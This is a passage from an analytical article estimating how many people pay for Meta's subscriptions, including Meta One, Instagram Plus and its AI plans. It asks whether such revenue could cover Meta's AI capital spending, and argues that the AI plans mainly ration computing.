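Appfigures' estimates allow a rough check on Meta's 15 million. They imply about $22 million in purchases over the 30 days to 15 September, from 23 days at $426,000 a day and 7 days at $1.728 million a day. A monthly subscriber pays once in 30 days, so dividing $22 million by the average price gives the number of subscriptions that people paid for.

The average price is unknown because Meta charges far less in some countries than in the United States. At an average of $3, there would be about 7 million paid subscriptions, and at $2 about 11 million. These estimates overcount by treating every purchase as a Meta One subscription and undercount by leaving out WhatsApp Plus. They could also be about 40% higher if Appfigures had already deducted the stores' commission.

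The check has too many unknowns to produce a reliable count. But Instagram and Facebook alone could have reached 15 million paid subscriptions only if the average price were very low and Meta Verified had earned almost nothing. Several million on those two apps fits the estimates better. The rest of the 15 million would then be trials, cancelled plans and WhatsApp Plus.

Americans accounted for 32% of Instagram's revenue from purchases and 39% of Facebook's after the jump, according to Ammon News. Both shares were roughly 10% above their usual level. Rojas concludes that Americans are more likely to subscribe than people elsewhere. That may be true, but Americans also pay more, so their share of revenue is larger than their share of subscribers. If subscribers elsewhere paid $2 on average, Americans could bring in 32% of Instagram's revenue while making up about 19% of its subscribers.

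### Knowing about Meta AI and using it

For the AI plans, EMARKETER's survey of use is more informative than the app-store estimates. In it, nine in ten US internet users had heard of Meta AI and 28.3% had tried it, so more than two thirds of those who had heard of the chatbot had never knowingly used it. EMARKETER published the result in late summer 2026 in a short summary that gives neither the sample size nor the survey dates, so the 28.3% figure may not be accurate to a decimal place.

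Few people who try a chatbot are also likely to pay for it. If 5% of the people who have tried Meta AI subscribed, they would make up 1.4% of US internet users, which might still be several million Americans. But 5% would be hard to reach, because it is close to ChatGPT's rate among people who use it every week.

The survey matters much less for the app subscriptions, because someone who has never opened Meta AI can still want to pin more chats in WhatsApp.

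### How many chatbot users pay?

About one in twenty ChatGPT users pays for it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that 5% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users were subscribers. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, which is about 5.6%. The subscriber count may include people who weren't paying, since OpenAI had been giving away a year of ChatGPT Go in India. The rate may also have changed since February, because OpenAI has made both its free version and its $20 plan more generous.

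The table sets this beside Meta's figure and the estimates for other apps that Social Media Today published.

| Service | Subscribers as a share of users |
| --- | --- |
| Meta One, including trials | 0.4% of daily users |
| X Premium | Under 1% |
| Snapchat+ | About 2.6% |
| YouTube Premium | About 4.5% |
| ChatGPT | About 5.6% of weekly users |

These shares are not strictly comparable. More people use a service in a month than on any one day, so Meta's share would be even lower if based on monthly users. Meta One was also less than four months old when Meta gave its figure, while the other subscriptions had been on sale for years.

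Comparing chatbots is harder because Meta doesn't say how many people have bought an AI plan. Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users in late 2025. If 5.6% of a billion people paid, Meta would have 56 million AI subscribers, nearly four times its total subscriptions and trials across all products.

Meta is unlikely to get near that rate soon. People open ChatGPT because they want to use a chatbot, but many come across Meta AI while doing something else. Meta's AI plans also add less to the free version than ChatGPT's $20 plan does. The heaviest AI users, who would be Meta's best prospects, are the most likely to be paying another company already.

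### A huge audience and a reluctant one

Meta's big advantage is the size of its audience. Xinhua reports that 3.64 billion people used Meta's apps on an average day in September, about 100 million more than a year earlier. If 1% of them subscribed, Meta would have 36 million customers, and at Snapchat's rate it would have about 95 million. Meta can advertise the plans inside apps they already open every day, and they can pay through an app store that often has their card details.

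The many online complaints about Meta One are weak evidence that people are reluctant to pay for it. After the September launch, the horror writer Joe Hill asked Meta on Threads for a deal "where you pay ME and I get no AI at all", according to TechRadar's *Can we work out a deal where you pay ME*, which suggests that people might rather pay to make Meta's AI go away. Hill's joke may well express a common feeling, but it is one person's post, and the hostile replies to Mosseri that Combs described are no stronger as evidence. People also complain about products they go on to buy. Several million people may already be paying for the app subscriptions, so a few popular jokes can't show that the plans are failing.

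EMARKETER's survey is better evidence of reluctance because it includes people who didn't feel strongly enough to post an opinion. Meta can probably sell many more app subscriptions to people who already like Instagram and WhatsApp. To sell AI plans on their own merits, it first has to get many more of those people to use Meta AI often enough to reach the free limits.

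## Can subscriptions pay for Meta's AI spending?

Subscriptions cannot pay for Meta's AI spending now, and no plausible number of subscribers would change that in the next few years. Meta's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its other revenue, which includes all its subscriptions and WhatsApp's paid messaging, was $1.1 billion, enough to cover about three days of that spending. Subscriptions are much more likely to cover the far smaller cost of serving the chatbot's heavy users.

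### The size of the bill

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. Meta's operations brought in about $32 billion in each of the first three quarters of 2026, but its capital expenditure rose so fast that free cash flow turned negative. The first-half figures come from Meta's July results. Xinhua reports the third quarter's capital expenditure and free cash flow, and *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) gives that quarter's cash from operations.

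| $ billion, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash from operations | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| Other revenue | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Meta still made a net profit of $9.9 billion in the third quarter despite negative free cash flow, because a new data centre reduces cash as soon as Meta pays for it but reduces profit gradually over the years it is in use.

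Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. It had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so it would spend another $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three months. Cash from operations would have to rise by half to cover the low end of that range. The fourth quarter is usually the best for adverts, but Meta forecasts revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, only 13% to 18% more than in the third quarter.

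Meta has not given a spending figure for 2027. 第一财经's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026) reports that the company expects to keep investing heavily and to see strong revenue growth. Prior's *$70 Billion Forecasting Gap Puts Meta Platforms* (2026) reports that the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects spending of more than $225 billion in 2027 and $252 billion in 2028. Stock market analysts expect about $210 billion and $227 billion for the same years.

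The two groups disagree more about the size of Meta's cash deficit. S&P forecasts a total deficit of $132 billion from 2026 through 2028, while the analysts forecast $61 billion. Meta had $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, which could cover the smaller deficit but not the larger one.

On 30 October S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative. One reason it gave was that Meta's ability to make money from AI is "more limited than that of its peers", according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). A negative outlook means S&P may cut the rating within two years. Meta would still be a very safe borrower after a one-step cut from its current AA-.

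Meta is already raising money from lenders and investors. It borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter. It bought back no shares in the first half of the year, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. In late October it launched a $35 billion sale of new shares, part of a plan to raise up to $95 billion. To bring in that $35 billion from subscriptions, Meta would need 365 million people to pay for Meta One Core for a year.

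### How many subscribers would it take?

Collecting $10 billion a year from subscriptions would be difficult but is imaginable for Meta. At US prices, Core costs $95.88 a year and Premium costs $239.88, so Meta would need about 104 million Core subscribers or 42 million Premium subscribers. The Core figure equals 2.9% of the people who use Meta's apps on an average day, slightly above the share of Snapchat's users who pay for Snapchat+.

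To match $140 billion, the middle of Meta's spending forecast for 2026, Meta would need 1.46 billion Core subscribers (40% of its daily users) or 584 million Premium subscribers (16%). OpenAI, which has the most popular chatbot in the world, had a little over 50 million consumer subscribers in February.

These numbers are also based on Meta keeping the whole fee. Apple and Google take a commission of up to 30% on purchases in their app stores. Meta then has to pay for the subscriber's AI use. The best public guide to that cost is the one cent per image that Meta charges software developers. Meta also pays tax on its profit, and in July it expected a rate of 15% to 17% for the rest of the year. The table is based on 100 images a month for a Core subscriber, 500 for a Premium subscriber, and a tax rate of 16%.

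| US dollars a month | Meta One Core | Meta One Premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 7.99 | 19.99 |
| App store commission at 30% | −2.40 | −6.00 |
| Images at one cent each | −1.00 | −5.00 |
| Tax at 16% of what remains | −0.73 | −1.44 |
| Left for Meta | 3.86 | 7.55 |

On these assumptions, Meta keeps a little under half of each Core fee and less than 40% of each Premium fee, so it needs proportionally more subscribers.

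| Yearly target | Core, full fee | Core, after deductions | Premium, full fee | Premium, after deductions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 104 million | 216 million | 42 million | 110 million |
| $140 billion | 1.46 billion | 3.02 billion | 584 million | 1.54 billion |

The deductions are probably too large for a comparison with capital expenditure. Meta's developer price presumably covers some of the cost of the chips that make the images, which the $140 billion also includes, so the table counts part of the hardware twice. Meta can also deduct the cost of data centres from its taxable income. In the first half of 2026 it paid only $2 billion in income tax, about 5% of its profit before tax. The requirement for each plan is therefore between the two columns, if everyone pays US prices.

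Most people would not pay US prices, though, which raises the requirement further. Core costs less in India than in the US, and many of Meta's daily users live in countries where even the Indian price would be too high. It is unrealistic to expect 3 billion people to pay for the same product, but even the most favourable number in the second row, 584 million, is about eleven times OpenAI's total.

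### Why matching a year's capital expenditure is too strict

A data centre that Meta pays for in 2026 will still be working in 2030, so it makes little sense to expect 2026 subscribers to pay for all of it. Accountants spread an asset's cost over the years it will be in use, and call each year's share depreciation. In the second quarter, Meta's depreciation and amortisation (a similar charge for assets such as patents) came to $6.4 billion, about a fifth of what it spent on new assets.

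If the $140 billion buys assets that last seven years on average, the yearly cost is $20 billion. About 300 million Core subscribers at the US price would cover that after the stores' commission. Seven years is only a convenient middle figure, since chips wear out or become obsolete sooner and buildings last much longer.

Consumer AI also accounts for only part of that $20 billion. Meta uses the same kinds of chips to choose adverts and posts, train its models, and serve software developers. It doesn't publish how the spending is split, but if the chatbot and the AI tools in its apps took a quarter of the total, they would cost $5 billion a year. About 75 million Core subscribers, or 2% of Meta's daily users, would cover that. If subscribers paid half the US price on average, Meta would need 4%.

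Meta would need between 75 million and 3 billion subscribers, depending on which costs the subscriptions have to cover. The lower number is a reasonable goal for a company of Meta's size, although it is still several times the total number of subscriptions and trials Meta had counted by September.

The gentler test also has a weakness, because depreciation postpones the cost of the hardware without reducing it. If Meta spent $140 billion every year on assets that last seven years, depreciation would be $20 billion in the first year, $40 billion in the second, and $140 billion from the seventh year on. Meta is still in the early years of such an increase. The value of its property and equipment rose from $176 billion to $226 billion in the first six months of 2026, and most of the depreciation on the new assets is still to come.

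Capital expenditure also leaves out many AI costs, such as researchers' pay, electricity, and computing power rented from other companies. On the October earnings call, finance chief Susan Li said Meta's costs had risen partly because of outside cloud services and payments for other companies' AI models, according to 东方财富网's translation. Research and development cost Meta $21.7 billion in the second quarter, up from $12.9 billion a year earlier. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, but a fair test of whether subscriptions can cover Meta's AI costs would have to include part of it.

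### Adverts are where the return comes from

In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's advertising revenue rose by $12.8 billion from a year earlier. Its other revenue, from subscriptions and paid messaging, rose by $0.4 billion, so advertising added about 30 times as much. In the third quarter, the increases were $13.0 billion and $0.4 billion.

Some of the advertising growth would have happened without AI, because Meta had 3% more daily users than a year earlier and the wider economy affects what advertisers will pay. But even a thirtieth of the advertising growth would match the whole increase in other revenue. If AI accounted for a tenth, which seems cautious, it brought in $1.3 billion more in that quarter than a year earlier, three times the increase in other revenue.

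Meta has some evidence that AI contributes more than this. Li said in October that a change to how Meta judges relevance on Instagram had increased the time people spend watching reels there by more than 4%. On Facebook, a new system that uses ideas from language models to find posts a person might like increased viewing time for reels by 1%. More viewing time gives Meta more places to put adverts. These are Meta's own measurements of single changes, and it has reason to pick the best ones. But Meta can test such changes by showing them to some users and not others, which makes the results fairly trustworthy.

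It is harder to show that the increase in spending has paid off. Meta's quarterly capital expenditure rose 80% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but advertising revenue growth did not speed up. Advertising revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2026, and PPC Land reported the same growth rate for the third quarter of 2025. This doesn't prove that the money was wasted, because much of the new hardware isn't running yet, and keeping up the same percentage growth on a larger base takes a larger increase in dollars.

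In July, Deutsche Bank's analysts also saw little clear sign of additional income from generative AI (models that produce text and images, as the chatbot does) on Instagram and Facebook, according to 中财网's *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026). Deutsche Bank and Li could both be right, because Meta's older ranking systems can improve adverts even if generative AI has so far earned very little.

Higher costs have also offset much of the gain in revenue. In the second quarter, Meta's revenue rose by $13.3 billion from a year earlier, but its costs rose by $15.0 billion, of which $3.6 billion came from legal charges and redundancy payments. In the third quarter, its revenue grew 26%, while its operating profit, excluding a legal settlement of almost $10 billion, grew 11%.

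S&P's comparison with Meta's peers is about this dependence on adverts. Alphabet, which owns Google, also had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion in the third quarter. But it rents out computing power through Google Cloud, whose revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion that quarter, 28 times Meta's other revenue. Google's customers pay directly for the chips they rent, whereas Meta mostly has to earn its money back through slightly better adverts. Renting out computing power on a large scale, as Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might, would probably do more to address S&P's concern than Meta One could.

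### Projections and what they assume

The most common way to estimate subscription revenue is to multiply a share of Meta's users by a price. If 5% of them paid $3.99 a month, Meta would collect $8.4 billion a year. This estimate relies on several optimistic assumptions, even though 5% looks modest.

The calculation assumes that 175 million people would subscribe, which is 5% of 3.5 billion users. That user base is nearly everyone who opens one of Meta's apps on an average day. Only about 4.5% of YouTube's users have YouTube Premium, which offers much more than Instagram Plus. The calculation also uses the US price of $3.99, and Meta charges much less in some countries.

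| Assumptions | Subscribers | Income a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of users pay $3.99 a month | 175 million | $8.4 billion |
| 2.6% pay $3.99, as a share equal to Snapchat+'s | 91 million | $4.4 billion |
| 2.6% pay $2 on average | 91 million | $2.2 billion |
| The same, after a 30% commission | 91 million | $1.5 billion |

Three changes, none of them extreme, reduce the estimate by more than four fifths. The estimate in the last row may still be too high, because Snapchat+ took more than three years to reach its present share. A year's subscription revenue of $1.5 billion would pay for four days of capital expenditure at the third quarter's rate.

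The projection also leaves out possible income from Core, Premium and the business plans, which cost up to $499 a month. If the same 5% of users all paid $7.99 a month for Core, Meta would collect $16.8 billion a year, or 12% of this year's capital expenditure. In practice, a few customers would pay a lot and many would pay a dollar or two, and Meta hasn't published enough to estimate the average.

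The current evidence points to far less than any of these rows. Rojas valued September's jump in Instagram and Facebook in-app purchases at $475 million a year, or 0.3% of $140 billion, and even that assumes the pace of one unusual week continues.

Investors are making a much bolder assumption about the industry. Forecasts for the large technology companies rely on AI revenue catching up with capital expenditure in the second half of 2027, according to Bank of America strategist Savita Subramanian, whom 许 cites in *Meta三季报前瞻*. Meta's capital expenditure for that half-year alone could exceed $100 billion. Subscriptions can supply only a small fraction of that, so for Meta the assumption only makes sense if "AI revenue" includes advertising that AI has improved. Nobody can measure precisely how much advertising revenue AI adds, so people could look at the same accounts in 2027 and disagree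 about whether the assumption had come true.

### A second income

Supporters of the subscriptions can reasonably reply that a new business doesn't have to pay for all of Meta's investments. Digital Watch's *Meta turns to subscriptions amid growing AI infrastructure costs* describes Meta One as part of an effort to rely less on advertising, and a few billion dollars a year would help with that.

An average user who subscribes to Core at the US price roughly doubles what Meta earns from them. After a 30% commission, Meta keeps $5.59 of the monthly fee, slightly more than the $5.50 or so it earns from showing adverts to an average user, and Core subscribers still see adverts. Subscribers also tend to keep paying in months when advertisers cut back, and privacy rules that make adverts less valuable don't reduce the value of features such as custom icons.

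Zuckerberg said in October that Meta doesn't price its hardware to make a large profit, and that he expects rising sales of its smart glasses, together with the Muse agent, to increase the number of paying subscribers considerably. Businesses are another source of growth, since they now pay for the business agent's replies and for many of their own replies.

Other revenue grew 59% in the third quarter, which is fast for a line that already brings in more than $1 billion a quarter. The table shows S&P's forecasts of capital expenditure alongside what other revenue would be if it reached $4.2 billion in 2026 and then kept growing at 59% a year.

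| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other revenue, growing 59% a year | $4.2 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Capital expenditure, S&P's forecast | $140 billion | Over $225 billion | $252 billion |
| Other revenue as a share of it | 3% | 3% | 4% |

Other revenue would pass $10 billion in two years if it kept growing at 59%, but it would still cover about the same share of the spending as it does now. Few businesses sustain that growth rate, so this is close to a best case.

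The growth rate of other revenue is also a poor guide to Meta One, because that revenue includes WhatsApp's paid messaging. Meta began charging businesses for ordinary WhatsApp replies in October, so other revenue will probably jump in the fourth quarter even if no one else subscribes to Meta One.

### Or a distraction?

Sceptics can argue that the same effort might earn Meta more in advertising. A 1% increase in advertising revenue would be worth about $2.5 billion a year. To earn as much from Core, Meta would need 26 million subscribers paying the full US price, and it would have to collect the money through Apple and Google and handle cancellations and complaints. Li credited single changes to Meta's models with gains of several per cent in clicks or viewing time. Those gains don't produce the same percentage increase in revenue, but Meta makes many such changes every quarter.

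The subscriptions could also damage the advertising business. Story Preview makes Instagram's viewer list less reliable for everyone who doesn't pay, and tight limits on free AI use could annoy people who see Meta's adverts every day. If a subscription earned Meta $1.5 billion a year but made people use the apps 1% less, Meta would probably lose money on it. There is no evidence that this is happening. Time spent on Instagram reached a record in the third quarter, several months after the app subscriptions went on sale.

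The sceptics are clearly right that subscriptions won't cover Meta's capital expenditure, since the revenue falls far short in every calculation. They are less convincing when they argue that Meta therefore shouldn't sell subscriptions. Most of the app features are cheap to build, and Meta can sell custom icons while also improving its adverts. Snapchat has earned meaningful income from similar features with a much smaller audience.

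### What Meta's executives have claimed

Meta committed to the spending well before it had any paid AI plans to sell. Its chief executive told the *Cheeky Pint* podcast in October that the company decided at the end of 2025 to "write this check" for perhaps $100 billion or $200 billion, although "we haven't seen the models yet". He was partly joking, but his account makes it very unlikely that forecasts of chatbot subscriptions had much influence on the decision.

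In Meta's third-quarter results, Zuckerberg said that "our investments are paying off". On the earnings call the same day, Li said that investments in Meta's AI laboratory "will take longer to generate returns than those in our core business", a remark that Prior quotes. The two statements are consistent if Zuckerberg meant the systems that choose adverts and posts. Li's is more relevant here because the laboratory makes the models behind the chatbot.

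Meta made the same distinction when it announced its financing plans on 26 October. It said AI had already produced returns by keeping people in its apps for longer and making adverts work better, according to 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026). It plans to pay for further investment with debt, partnerships, new shares and cash from its operations, only a small part of which comes from subscriptions.

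After S&P's warning, a spokesperson told Reuters that Meta "respectfully" disagreed about its ability to make money from AI, but gave no figures. Meta could strengthen its reply by publishing what its AI products earn, as Alphabet does for Google Cloud. The fact that it hasn't suggests that the amount is still small.

Zuckerberg gives subscriptions a supporting role even for the Muse agent, the AI product he talks about most. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he expects the agent to earn more per user than Meta's apps do, mainly from fees that businesses pay when it helps them make a sale. This is the most ambitious claim Meta has made about income from consumer AI, yet users themselves pay only if they want more tokens or better models.

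### Subscriptions as a way to ration computing

Zuckerberg's description of who pays for the agent also fits the AI part of Meta One. Most people use the product for free, and those who use a lot of computing have to pay or stop. The plans may therefore be meant mainly to limit use, with the fees as a secondary benefit.

Suppose 100 people each want to make videos that would cost Meta $10 a month, or $1,000 in total. Meta then limits each person's free use to videos that cost it $1, and offers Core at $7.99 to anyone who wants more. Five people subscribe and make all their videos, while the other 95 stay within the free limit. Meta's costs fall by $855 to $145, and it collects about $40 in fees before commission. More than nine tenths of the benefit comes from people who don't subscribe. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how a free limit can be worth having even if hardly anyone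 pays to exceed it.

A cap with no paid plan would be worth about as much to Meta, since it would save $900 but bring in no fees. Letting users pay to exceed the cap, however, gives the keenest ones an alternative to leaving for ChatGPT or Gemini, and shows Meta which of them value the videos most. This shares out computing capacity better than stopping everyone at the same point. Meta is short of that capacity, and other companies would pay well for any that free users leave unused.

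The design of the AI plans supports this reading. Meta limits images and videos, which are expensive to generate, and lists no paid benefit for quick text questions, which are cheap to answer. If Meta mainly wanted income, it would have tried harder to give ordinary chatbot users a reason to pay, such as the better text models OpenAI and Google offer at $20.

Meta sells Meta One's Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus to make money rather than to ration computing, because they use almost no extra computing. The same was true of the feature on Meta's glasses that it tried to limit to three hours a month. Meta sells Core for both reasons.

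As AI gets cheaper to run, changes to Meta's free limits on images and videos should show whether the AI plans are mainly meant to ration computing or to earn income. If Meta mainly wants to ration computing, it will probably raise the limits. If it mainly wants income, it has reason to keep or lower them and let the profit on each subscriber grow.
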